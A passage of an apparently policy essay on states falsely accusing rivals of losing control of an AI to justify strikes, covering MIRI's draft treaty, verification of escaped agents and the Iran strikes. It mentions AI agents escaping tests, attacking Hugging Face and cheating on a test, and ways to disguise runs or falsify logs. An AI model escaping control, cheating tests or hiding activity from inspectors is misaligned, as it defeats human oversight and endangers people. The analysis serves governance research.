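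Its main evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had secretly collected near the factory months earlier. A laboratory found EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, in the sample. American officials said that EMPTA had no ordinary commercial use. They also said that Osama bin Laden had financial links to the Sudanese military industry, which they connected to the factory.

The case began to weaken within days. An intelligence official had told reporters that the government knew of no commercial products from the factory, but al-Shifa made medicines for people and animals and had a UN-approved contract to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. Officials had not known that a Saudi businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory that spring. The Treasury froze his American bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued. Some chemists suggested that the laboratory might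 have mistaken a pesticide or its residue for EMPTA.

A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers tested samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA. This evidence was limited because he took the samples after the explosions and a fire, so they could not show what had been in the ground when the agent visited. A second sample before the strike would have been much more useful. In July 1998, CIA analysts had recommended collecting more soil, according to an investigation The New York Times published the following year. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which later doubted the claims about the aluminium tubes, had also questioned the evidence against the factory. After the strike, a senior State Department official stopped the bureau from writing a report on its doubts.

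Sudan asked the Security Council to send a team to examine the site, and Arab governments supported the request. The American deputy ambassador, Peter Burleigh, said he saw no purpose in a fact-finding mission because Washington already had credible information. The Council discussed the request in private and never sent anyone. Sudan had opened the ruins to foreign journalists, but it could not make the United States hand over the soil sample.

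Nobody has proved that the factory was innocent. The 9/11 Commission reported that Clinton and his senior advisers still defended their judgment, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. Idris and his company sued the US government, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, holding that judges could not decide whether the president had been right to attack.

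The claim about Al-Shifa was probably mistaken or exaggerated, as there is no good evidence that officials invented the soil sample. The embassy bombings gave Clinton an obvious reason to strike al-Qaeda, though some critics called the claim a pretext because he was in the middle of a sex scandal. An accusation about an AI could rest on even less evidence. A chemist can return to a site and take more soil, but bombing a data centre may destroy the only complete record of what its AI was doing.

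### Would losing control of an AI count as an imminent attack?

Lawyers who accept that a state may use force before it is attacked often start with an 1837 raid in which British forces crossed from Canada and burned the Caroline, an American steamer supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

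Since 2001 some governments and lawyers have interpreted imminence more loosely. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states consider how likely and how large an attack would be, and whether they would have another chance to stop it. A state that accused a rival of losing control of an AI would rely heavily on the last factor. It could argue that this is the last chance to act because nobody can recall an AI once it has spread. But even if this were the last chance, that would not show that the AI is dangerous or that anyone has lost control of it.

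The legal position depends on what the accuser alleges:

| Allegation | Where it fits | What the accuser would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway AI is killing people or destroying property in the accusing state | Closest to an armed attack | The damage, where it came from, and that the accused state cannot or will not stop it |
| An AI is about to break out and do such damage | Pre-emptive attack, which some lawyers accept | Also that the breakout is close and that only force can prevent it |
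| A careless laboratory may lose control one day | Preventive attack, which most lawyers reject | No proof would be enough without the Security Council's approval |
| An AI has broken into foreign computers and copied data | Normally too minor to be an armed attack | The intrusion, to support a demand for an explanation or compensation |

Even the allegation in the first row is legally difficult, because by definition the accused state is not directing the AI. Since 2001 the United States and some other governments have claimed a right to attack armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many states dispute this doctrine, but an accuser could easily apply the word "unable" to a state that has lost control of an AI. The accuser would still have to treat the AI as an attacker. In the oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice gave weight to the lack of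 evidence that anyone had aimed the mines or the missile specifically at the United States. An AI that damages a foreign network while trying to cheat on a test isn't aiming at a state either.

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI. They think China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack. They were writing about ordinary research, so their conclusion might not apply to an AI that had already escaped. They also argue that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force at all. If they are right, much of the covert sabotage that MAIM's supporters propose would not need the proof that a missile strike requires, though it could still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs.

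Other writers would relax the test or deal with the danger earlier. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would let AI systems authorise force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, which they call a highly provocative position. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, proposes rules for the period before a war, while states are still developing disruptive military technology. Such rules would suit the careless laboratory in the third row better, because other states could raise the problem while there was still time to fix it.

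Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, wants lawyers to respond to technology leaders' warnings about AI. His paper with Walton, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), calls for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. An accuser could quote the same warnings to argue that the danger was grave. But a general warning is not evidence that a particular system has escaped or is about to. Without such evidence, the claim belongs in the third row of the table.

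### Could the accused state clear its name in court?

Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine partly by falsely alleging that Ukraine was committing genocide in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Both countries belong to the Genocide Convention of 1948, and Article IX lets members take disputes about it to the International Court of Justice. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, Ukraine took the unusual step of asking the Court to declare that Ukraine had not committed genocide there, and that Russia had no right to use force on the basis of a false allegation.

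The Court ruled on the urgent part of the request in eighteen days. On 16 March it ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations. The judges said they had seen no evidence to support the allegation of genocide, and doubted that the convention allowed one state to invade another to stop genocide. Russia, which had stayed away from the hearing, ignored the order.

In February 2024 the Court narrowed the case. It agreed to decide whether there was credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in the two regions. But it ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Russia's use of force, because attacking another state over a false allegation of genocide does not in itself violate the Genocide Convention. Ukraine therefore cannot use this treaty to have the invasion declared unlawful, even if the Court finds no credible evidence of genocide. In December 2025 the Court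 admitted counter-claims in which Russia accuses Ukraine of genocide, and the case is still pending nearly five years after Ukraine brought it.

A state falsely accused of losing control of an AI would struggle to bring its accuser before the International Court of Justice. The Court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and no worldwide treaty on losing control of AI provides that consent. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, and it doesn't require them to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, with conditions. China and the United States have opted out of the Court's automatic jurisdiction even under the Genocide Convention.

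*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty to guard against catastrophic AI risks because people have a right to life. An accuser could use this argument to describe a laboratory's poor safety as a breach of human rights, but such a breach would not allow anyone to bomb the laboratory. The argument would help the accused state less, because the main worldwide treaty protecting the right to life does not let one member sue another at the Court.

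An accused state might be able to sue under an old trade treaty, as Iran and Nicaragua did. A future AI treaty could include a clause like Article IX of the Genocide Convention, worded so that judges could rule on the attack as well as the accusation. A court can respond within weeks, as it did with its first order in Ukraine's case. That would be fast enough to influence other governments but probably too slow to stop a strike.

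### Would a narrow legal ground restrain the attacker?

If states agreed that a proven loss of control could justify force, dishonest governments might use the new rule as a pretext. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, a 2006 article by the law professor Ryan Goodman, responds to a similar objection. Many lawyers opposed letting states invade to stop atrocities without the Security Council's approval, because they feared that aggressors would pretend to be rescuing people. Goodman argued that such a rule could discourage wars of aggression, even if some leaders used it dishonestly.

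Goodman argues that a leader who gives a humanitarian reason for a war he wants for other purposes may be held back by that reason. He has to persuade the public, officials and allies that the war is about saving people, and they start to judge it on those terms. That makes it harder for him to demand territory, and easier for the other side to prevent war by addressing the stated complaint. Goodman draws on research suggesting that disputes over humanitarian issues escalate less readily than disputes over territory.

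If a government says it must act because nobody can stop an AI system, its rival could respond by switching the system off in front of witnesses. If the government still wanted to attack, or also bombed the rival's air bases, its allies would have good reason to doubt its motives.

Goodman's argument does not fit the Iraq war well, however. The Bush administration went to war even though inspectors had not found weapons. Russia's allegation of genocide did not keep its war limited either. Goodman does not claim that the effect always occurs, but these governments had already decided on war, and a safeguard against pretexts most needs to stop governments like them.

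A bigger problem is that the restraint he describes takes weeks or months of argument. The attack on al-Shifa came without any public debate about the factory. A government claiming that an AI will escape by morning could strike before anyone had time to hold it to its stated reason.

The argument also assumes that governments still feel obliged to give legal reasons. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States abandoned even the pretence of legality in its 2026 attack on Iran. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Lawyering Without Law*, the law professor Tom Dannenbaum argues that it is still worth calling such conduct illegal. Aslı Bâli, another law professor, suggests that Washington may be attacking the legal system itself. A government that no longer cares about legal reasons has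 little need for a new legal ground, but one that still needs allies, bases or votes may find it very useful. In that case, a narrow rule would be safer if it required the accuser, before any attack, to show its evidence and give the accused state a chance to shut the system down.

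## Would the safeguards in a draft AI treaty stop a false claim?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would give states a legal ground for attacking AI projects. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence because it believes that doing so with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Article XII of MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let members take "Protective Actions" against a forbidden project, from hacking to military strikes on its computers. It would bar them from using these actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims.

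MIRI does not present *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as finished law. The drafters write that they are not well versed in international law, and mention that members of Congress were among those who had asked for concrete proposals. But they recognized that states might abuse Article XII, and they wrote several rules to prevent it.

### What changed between the versions

The online draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency to run the treaty. In November 2025, MIRI replaced the agency with a looser coalition led by the United States and China, which MIRI's *Summary* describes.

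| | Online draft | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first, perhaps others later |
| How it decides | By majority, with no vetoes | Only if every member agrees |
| Who approves the inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the Council | Every member of the Council |
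| Who reviews an attack | The Council, which reports to all the treaty's members | The Council |

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the new council reflects who holds power over AI, and a small group can change the rules more quickly.

The later version of the draft keeps nearly the same wording for the safeguards in Article XII, with one correction. In the online text of MIRI's *Article XII*, an attack must end once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is over, but the draft sets up no body of that name. The later version gives this job to the coalition.

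The conference version, published in July 2026, leaves out the treaty's text and refers readers to the full report. It covers enforcement in one paragraph, in which states start with diplomacy and sanctions and can then turn to "other means at their disposal". Someone who read only this version would not learn that the draft allows military strikes or that it forbids pretexts.

### Why the drafters allow fast action

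If a superintelligence could kill everyone, no state could safely wait for it to attack before acting. MIRI therefore bases Article XII on the right of self-defence and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. It also wants to deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence, and worries that a country with enough chips could break the agreement and finish its project before anyone could intervene. MIRI adds that frightened states may attack with or without a treaty, so it is better to offer them alternatives.

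The drafters' precedents are the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The Iraqi precedent is awkward because Iraq had already destroyed its hidden chemical and biological weapons.

The main alternative to force is the dispute procedure in Article XI. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive in about a week if the Council voted promptly and both states gave the required approval of the team.

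The drafters hope that governments would wait for a ruling but accept that no agreement can force them to. Article I commits members to the procedure in general terms, but Article XII does not require them to follow it before attacking, and inspection is not among the four steps it lists to take before using force.

### The clauses against the three cases

Suppose that similar rules had covered naval attacks in 1964, Iraqi weapons in 2003 and the Ukrainian laboratories in 2022.

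The draft treaty lets a state act on "credible evidence" that somebody is doing forbidden work or "imminently intends" to do it. It does not define credible evidence, and the attacking state decides whether it has any. This clause would not have stopped the earlier false claims. McNamara's five points seemed credible to the people in the room on 4 August, the Bush administration still trusted its own evidence after the inspectors had contradicted it, and Russia would have vouched for its own documents.

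It may be even easier to satisfy for AI. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised training run above the legal limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. An accuser could therefore attack over a real but harmless violation.

The draft treaty also makes force a last resort, after measures such as trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Russia would have failed this test in 2022, because it took its complaint about the laboratories to the Council only after invading. The United States would have passed in 2003, after years of sanctions and Council resolutions, even though the inspectors were still working. MIRI describes the rule as allowing force after states have exhausted the alternatives, but the treaty text requires only that other measures come first, not that the attacker wait to see whether they work.

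Even this duty lapses in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the draft does not define either. Johnson would surely have claimed an emergency. Powell's argument that the world could not wait for months would have served the same purpose in 2003, and Russia could have said that germs might escape at any moment. Because a government can bomb without first trying sanctions if it claims there is no time for them, the exception gives a false accuser a reason to exaggerate the urgency.

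The attacker must also publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is attacking, and promises to stop under stated conditions. The statement needs no evidence. This rule would have done little to stop Johnson, who was on television before the first bombs fell, or Bush, who could easily have written such a statement about Iraq. It would have been more useful in 2022, because Putin did not mention the laboratories on the first day, and a statement from that day would have shown that he added that claim later. But the attacker may delay its statement until "security permits", and Russia could have used those words to explain its ten days of silence.

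The ban on pretexts is the strongest safeguard because outsiders can apply it without seeing secret evidence. The American overthrow of Iraq's government in 2003 and Russia's declared annexation of four Ukrainian regions in 2022 would both have broken the rule, whether or not the alleged weapons existed. The raid of August 1964 would not have broken it, since it was short and took no territory. The ban would also miss the most likely false claim about AI, one the leading country uses to justify bombing a competitor's data centres to keep its lead. That strike would look exactly like a proper Protective Action, and the draft does not list commercial or technological advantage among the forbidden motives.

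An attack must stop when the treaty's officials certify that the forbidden work has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the danger has passed. In 1964 the raid ended too quickly for this rule to matter. In 2003 a certificate that Iraq had no weapons would have removed the stated reason for staying, but the government would already have fallen. In 2022 officials would have needed Russia's help to certify the laboratories under Russian control. In the two-member version of the treaty, either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions and so block the certificate that would end its own attack.

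Members also promise not to answer a "measured" Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. This could keep a strike made in good faith from growing into a war, but it would also protect a state that lied about its reasons. Had the treaty been in force in 2022, Russia could have argued that the sanctions other governments imposed on it were a breach. Those governments could have replied that an invasion was not measured, but nobody would have ruled on the question until later. The promise makes a false claim more attractive because a state caught lying afterwards could expect a lighter penalty.

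The Executive Council reviews each attack only after it has begun. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can order more monitoring, demand that the attacker give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. If the council's only members were the United States and China, and both had to agree, this review would probably have failed in all three cases. The United States would have judged itself in 1964 and 2003. In 2022 it would have had to agree with China, which backed Russia's call for an investigation that November. The fifteen-member council could outvote an attacker, but ten of the Security Council's fifteen members abstained on Russia's call, and a council that behaved the same way might not find a majority to condemn anyone.

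Countries outside the treaty would be in the worst position. Members could attack them, including states that had left the treaty, but only members can start the dispute procedure or request an inspection. A country that stayed out because it distrusted the great powers would have no formal way to clear its name. Members must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against outsiders. The draft cannot settle whether such an attack would be legal, because a treaty does not bind states that never joined it and the UN Charter overrides other agreements.

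### Would the draft cover a loss of control?

Article XII allows action against work "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence, which MIRI defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An ordinary model that has escaped from a test does not meet that definition, and staff who have lost control of it are not trying to deploy it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its framework focuses on the training of new systems, and that controlling the use of existing ones would be more invasive. The online draft has no emergency procedure for an escaped system. If such a treaty had taken effect after OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the attack would probably not have justified a Protective Action.

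A determined accuser could still make its claim fit the treaty's terms. It could say that the runaway system was already superintelligent, which nobody could quickly disprove, or that the system was training a successor on stolen chips, which would be illegal. Article XII covers any "State or other actor", so the accuser might also argue that the AI itself was the actor. The gap would therefore restrain honest governments more than dishonest ones, because an honest government facing a real escape would have to admit that the system was not superintelligent and that the treaty gave it no right to act.

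### Possible amendments and their costs

The treaty could require a state to show its evidence to a panel of specialists from countries with no part in the dispute before using military force. The state would have to submit the original data and any internal objections. In 1964, a linguist on the panel could have checked the NSA's translation against the original intercept. In 2003, the panel would have read the Energy Department's objections alongside the CIA's claims. Russia would have had little to submit in 2022, since by its own account it found much of its evidence during the invasion. If the emergency is real, the review would delay the response by hours, and each extra reader would make it more likely that a secret source is exposed or that the accused state learns of the coming strike.

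A short fixed delay, perhaps three days, would give inspectors time to visit, and either side could demand an inspection. At present, if the accuser and its rival both sat on the two-member council, the accuser could veto an inspection that might clear its rival. A state outside the treaty should have the same right to demand an inspection.

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of what waiting would cost. In it, a state that attacks only after an independent check confirms the emergency avoids 4,455 needless attacks. But it also misses the 90 real emergencies that the check fails to confirm, and it arrives too late for some share, q, of the other 810. Let W be the harm of a needless attack and D the harm of an emergency that nobody stops. Waiting is better if

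4,455W > (90 + 810q)D

If the delay is fatal in a tenth of the confirmed emergencies, waiting is better unless D is more than 26 times W. If it is fatal in half of them, the limit falls to 9 times W. Anyone who expects human extinction would set D far higher than either limit. They would object even to a delay that was never fatal, because inspectors would still miss some real emergencies and the limit would be about 50 times W. One compromise is to require the delay but not let the inspectors forbid the attack. A state that attacked against their findings would lose the treaty's protection from sanctions and reprisals, even if it was honest and the inspectors were wrong.

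A three-day wait matters less for the danger MIRI had in mind, a training run over the draft's limit, than for an AI that has escaped. MIRI measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 chips would need about 23 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. A state that discovered the run early would have time to wait, though one that discovered it on the last day would not. An AI already loose on the internet might do great harm in three days. In that case, the treaty could allow immediate steps short of military force, such as cutting network connections, while inspectors travelled to the site. If those steps failed, people would suffer harm that an earlier strike might have prevented.

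Neither the attacker nor the accused state should vote on inspections, certificates or the review of an attack. This would not slow the response to a real emergency, but it would require a council with more than two members. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, which would leave no treaty to use in a real emergency.

Finally, a state that attacked over a false claim could have to pay for the damage, even if the mistake was honest. Suppose a strike did $10 billion of damage. In the earlier illustration, 38 percent of accusations confirmed by one independent check were still false, so the attacker would face an average bill of $3.8 billion. A rich government that wanted the war for other reasons might pay it, while a poorer one with a true warning might hold back because it could not afford to be wrong. A common fund could cover the honest mistakes of states that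 had gone to the panel and waited for the inspectors. A state that had done neither would pay the whole bill, so a government with a true warning and no time to wait would have to risk that cost to act.

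## What could outside inspectors check, and would that restrain an attacker?

Making states wait for inspectors helps only if the inspectors can learn something useful in time. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, which leaves particles they can find many years later. An AI that escapes its developer's control leaves mostly computer records. The developer holds most of them, and no international inspectorate has the right to read them.

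### Six kinds of evidence

The times below are rough estimates for a developer that cooperates.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How soon outsiders could examine it | How someone could fake it | What the accused state would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and power records | The data centre and its electricity supplier | Hours for power, weeks for activity | Run the AI under the name of an ordinary job | How many chips it has and what they do |
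| Network traffic abroad | Telecoms firms, cloud companies and victims in other countries | Hours to days | Stage an attack from rented computers in the accused state | Little beyond the agent's known addresses and accounts |
| Tamper-evident logs | The developer | Minutes to detect later changes, weeks to read | Write false entries at the start | Research methods, if outsiders read the logs |
| Copies of the model elsewhere | Whoever finds one | Hours to identify a copy, but the search never ends | Steal the model and plant a copy | Enough about the model to identify it |
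| Earlier incident reports | The developer and its own government | Minutes | Backdate a report or leave out the worst details | Past failures and weak points |
| Staff testimony | Engineers and managers | One or two days | Coach or threaten the witnesses | Names, working methods and some secrets |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by the MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), is the fullest survey of ways to check on a rival's AI. They think governments could start physical inspections immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods would need years of research first. One would attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory. In late 2024 they estimated that engineers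 could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

These methods are meant to catch a forbidden training run, which needs a huge amount of computing. Inspectors would account for the chips' time and check that too little was left unexplained for such a run. This is much less useful against a runaway agent. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of their time over three days. That leaves 72,000 chip-hours unexplained. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, it uses 576 chip-hours in three days, so 125 copies could have been running in the unexplained time.

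Inspectors could also rerun some of the recorded jobs to see whether the results match. But if one of 1,000 jobs is a disguise and they rerun 100 at random, they have only a 10 percent chance of picking it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell what a chip is doing from its power use if a capable state is trying to fool them, though temporary access to the code would help.

Tamper-evident logs are easier to build. A computer calculates a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to a foreign university every hour, the developer cannot later rewrite the log without detection. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents. But it also doesn't show that an entry was true when the computer wrote it, and an agent that falsified the record before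 the hourly fingerprint was sent would leave a false log that passes the test.

The best answer to the claim that an AI "may have copied itself" is to show that a copy could not have left the building. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte of storage. A connection limited to 10 megabits a second can carry a great deal of text but would need more than nine days to send the whole model, so an agent that was loose for nine hours could not have sent a full copy by that route. Scher and Thiergart propose limits of this kind to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together. A laboratory could also use them to rebut a false accusation, but only if the limits were in place before the accusation and inspectors confirmed that there was no other way out.

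Interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. In the case of the stray password, the engineer who stopped the agent could explain what she meant by "It got out overnight". Her evidence would be much less reliable if an official from her own government were in the room.

### Reports filed before the quarrel

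An incident report is most convincing if the developer wrote it before anyone accused its government. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would make such reports compulsory in the United States. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a case that the model does not threaten national security. If it then discovered an event that weakened a claim in that case, it would have to report the event within 24 hours. A government agency could examine the model and order all the relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

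This definition covers near misses, so the record would include minor failures as well as disasters. But Ortega's scheme applies only to models released to the public, and most of the summer 2026 incidents happened during tests. Somani and colleagues recommended only that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, so the stray password would probably not qualify.

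These reports go to the developer's own government, which an accuser would say is lying. A digital fingerprint of each report, filed abroad the same day, would at least prove that nobody wrote the report later. Honest reporting also has a drawback that secrecy avoids, because a record of every near miss gives the accused state's rivals a list of real incidents to exaggerate.

### Seventy-two hours to clear a name

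Suppose the government accused over the stray password is innocent and wants to let inspectors in, and inspectors from neutral countries are ready to fly there. That is about the best position it could be in.

| Hours after the accusation | What happens | What outsiders have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The government denies the charge, orders the laboratory to keep all its records and sends fingerprints of the logs abroad | Almost nothing |
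| 6 to 24 | It publishes the shutdown record and any earlier incident report, gives foreign network companies the agent's addresses and invites inspectors | Its side of the story, in documents it supplied itself |
| 24 to 36 | The foreign university publishes its own records, and investigators in several countries report on their searches | The known intrusion has stopped, and nobody has found signs of another |
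| 36 to 60 | Inspectors reach the site, interview the engineer alone and watch staff cut the power to the suspect machines | The staff can stop whatever is running on those machines |
| 60 to 72 | Inspectors compare the logs with the fingerprints and publish a first finding | Nobody has altered the logs since the first hours |

The accused state has worked all day and told the truth, but at hour 24 outsiders still have only its word. If the accuser attacks on the first night, it does so before the useful evidence is available. Even at hour 72, nobody has shown that no copy of the AI exists anywhere.

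The accused government could save a day by cutting the power immediately and asking other countries to watch by satellite as the building cools. That would be good evidence against the claim that nobody can stop the AI. But if the accuser's real aim was to slow a competitor, the shutdown would partly achieve it, and the accuser could make the same accusation again once the machines were back on.

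Three days is also optimistic. The IAEA needed less than two weeks to answer Russia's dirty bomb claim, even with trained staff and an existing agreement. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes verification as crucial but very challenging and largely leaves it out of his plan for responding to an escaped AI. He argues that the response should work even if detection and verification work badly. That makes sense for a government switching off machines at home, where a false alarm harms its own people. Acting on poor verification is far more dangerous abroad, and he accepts that dealing with an AI established in many countries would require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

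### Iran before the first attack

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The two countries attacked together in February 2026. Both times, the attackers had a report on Iran's nuclear programme that IAEA inspectors had issued within the previous two weeks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings on Iran in 2025 were mixed. On 31 May the agency concluded that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but it saw "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 9 June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three sites Iran had never declared. He said Iran had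 not credibly explained the particles, had tried to clean up the sites, and had built up more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Until Iran cooperated, he said, the agency could not give an assurance that its programme was entirely peaceful.

Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators in March 2025 that American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb. She added that Iran's supreme leader had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though officials there were talking more openly about having nuclear weapons.

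On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in nearly two decades according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026). The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors in immediately. Israel attacked on 13 June and the agency cancelled the visit. Eight months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

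Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, gave his government's reasons for attacking Iran in a letter forwarded to the Security Council (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Sa'ar wrote that "reliable intelligence", none of which he attached, had confirmed in recent months that Iran was speeding up secret work on nuclear weapons. He called the threat "existential and imminent" and the attack the last chance to stop Iran from getting the bomb. He also cited the board's finding and the hundreds of ballistic missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in 2024.

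The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2025) says the United States was defending Israel and wanted to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. The letter refers to Iran's "potential development of a nuclear weapon" but does not claim that Iran was building one. The United States argued that Iran's record made it impossible to believe its claims of peaceful intentions.

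The attackers had a serious case for not waiting. Iran had hidden nuclear work before, and a state that insists on proof may get it only once the bomb exists. Inspectors can weigh uranium at a declared plant, but they may never see a small team designing a warhead in an ordinary office.

Critics answered that Iran's capacity to build a weapon was not an armed attack. An analysis on the legal website Just Security called the American claim of collective self-defence unconvincing. That claim depended on Israel's own attack being lawful. Iran had told the IAEA that enriching uranium to 60 percent was not prohibited, and that its whole stock of such uranium was under the agency's monitoring. The claim about monitoring was nearly true, since by the agency's later figures Iran had 440.9 kilograms when Israel attacked, and inspectors had verified 432.9.

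### The second attack

The IAEA lost much of that knowledge because of the first attack. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another resolution criticizing it.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 27 February 2026, the day before the second attack, reports that Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the sites that the bombing had missed but none that it had hit. The agency could no longer say where the enriched uranium was, how much there was or whether Iran was making more. Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, and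 unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

Iran argued that normal inspections were impossible while it was under threat of attack. The agency replied that Iran's legal duties did not depend on the threats ending. The agency had the better legal argument, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to show outsiders what survived. The first attack therefore made it easier to claim that Iran was hiding something before the second attack took place.

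American and Iranian negotiators had met on 26 February with Grossi present, and technical talks were due to begin in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. President Donald Trump said the aim was "eliminating imminent threats" (Miller Center transcript) and urged Iranians to "take over your government" (Fortune, 2026). On 4 March he told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

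Neither the inspectors nor American intelligence supported that figure. Grossi wrote that there had been no evidence of Iran building a bomb, although the uranium and the lack of access were "cause for serious concern" (Mammadov 2026, *No evidence of Iran building nuclear bomb*). He told CNN that there wasn't going to be a bomb "tomorrow or the day after tomorrow" (Newswav, *"No evidence of Iran building nuclear bomb," says IAEA DG*).

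Gabbard went further in written testimony on 18 March, stating that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 strikes. She left this out when she spoke, saying that time was short. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) compared her written testimony with Trump's claim. The official text of her speech, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), contains a vaguer statement that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear sites. When a senator asked whether the agencies had judged the nuclear threat imminent, she replied that only the president could determine that.

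Kim (2026) reports that one of her senior officials, the counterterrorism chief Joe Kent, had resigned the day before, saying that Iran posed no imminent threat. The White House rejected his claim. Zeale quotes the speaker of the House as saying that Kent had not been in the briefings and that officials had "exquisite intelligence". As in June, the public could not examine that intelligence.

The formal American explanation was more cautious than the president's. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) does not contain the two-week claim. It describes the attack as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and lists threats to American forces, shipping, allies and Israel. It accuses Iran of expanding its missile production to shield "efforts to reconstitute" its nuclear programme. It also interprets imminence very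 loosely, asking readers to judge it in the light of decades of Iranian conduct.

The letter says that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures because Iran would not negotiate in good faith. The day before the attack, the IAEA had described the talks as "ongoing". Both statements could be true, since negotiators can keep meeting after one side has given up hope. But the Center for International Policy points out that the two sides had just agreed to continue, and it treats the attack as a breach of good faith by the United States. It also argues that seeking to overthrow a government is illegal regardless of the nuclear evidence. The first day's bombing killed Iran's supreme leader, a choice of target that a nuclear danger alone would not easily explain.

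### What the inspections changed

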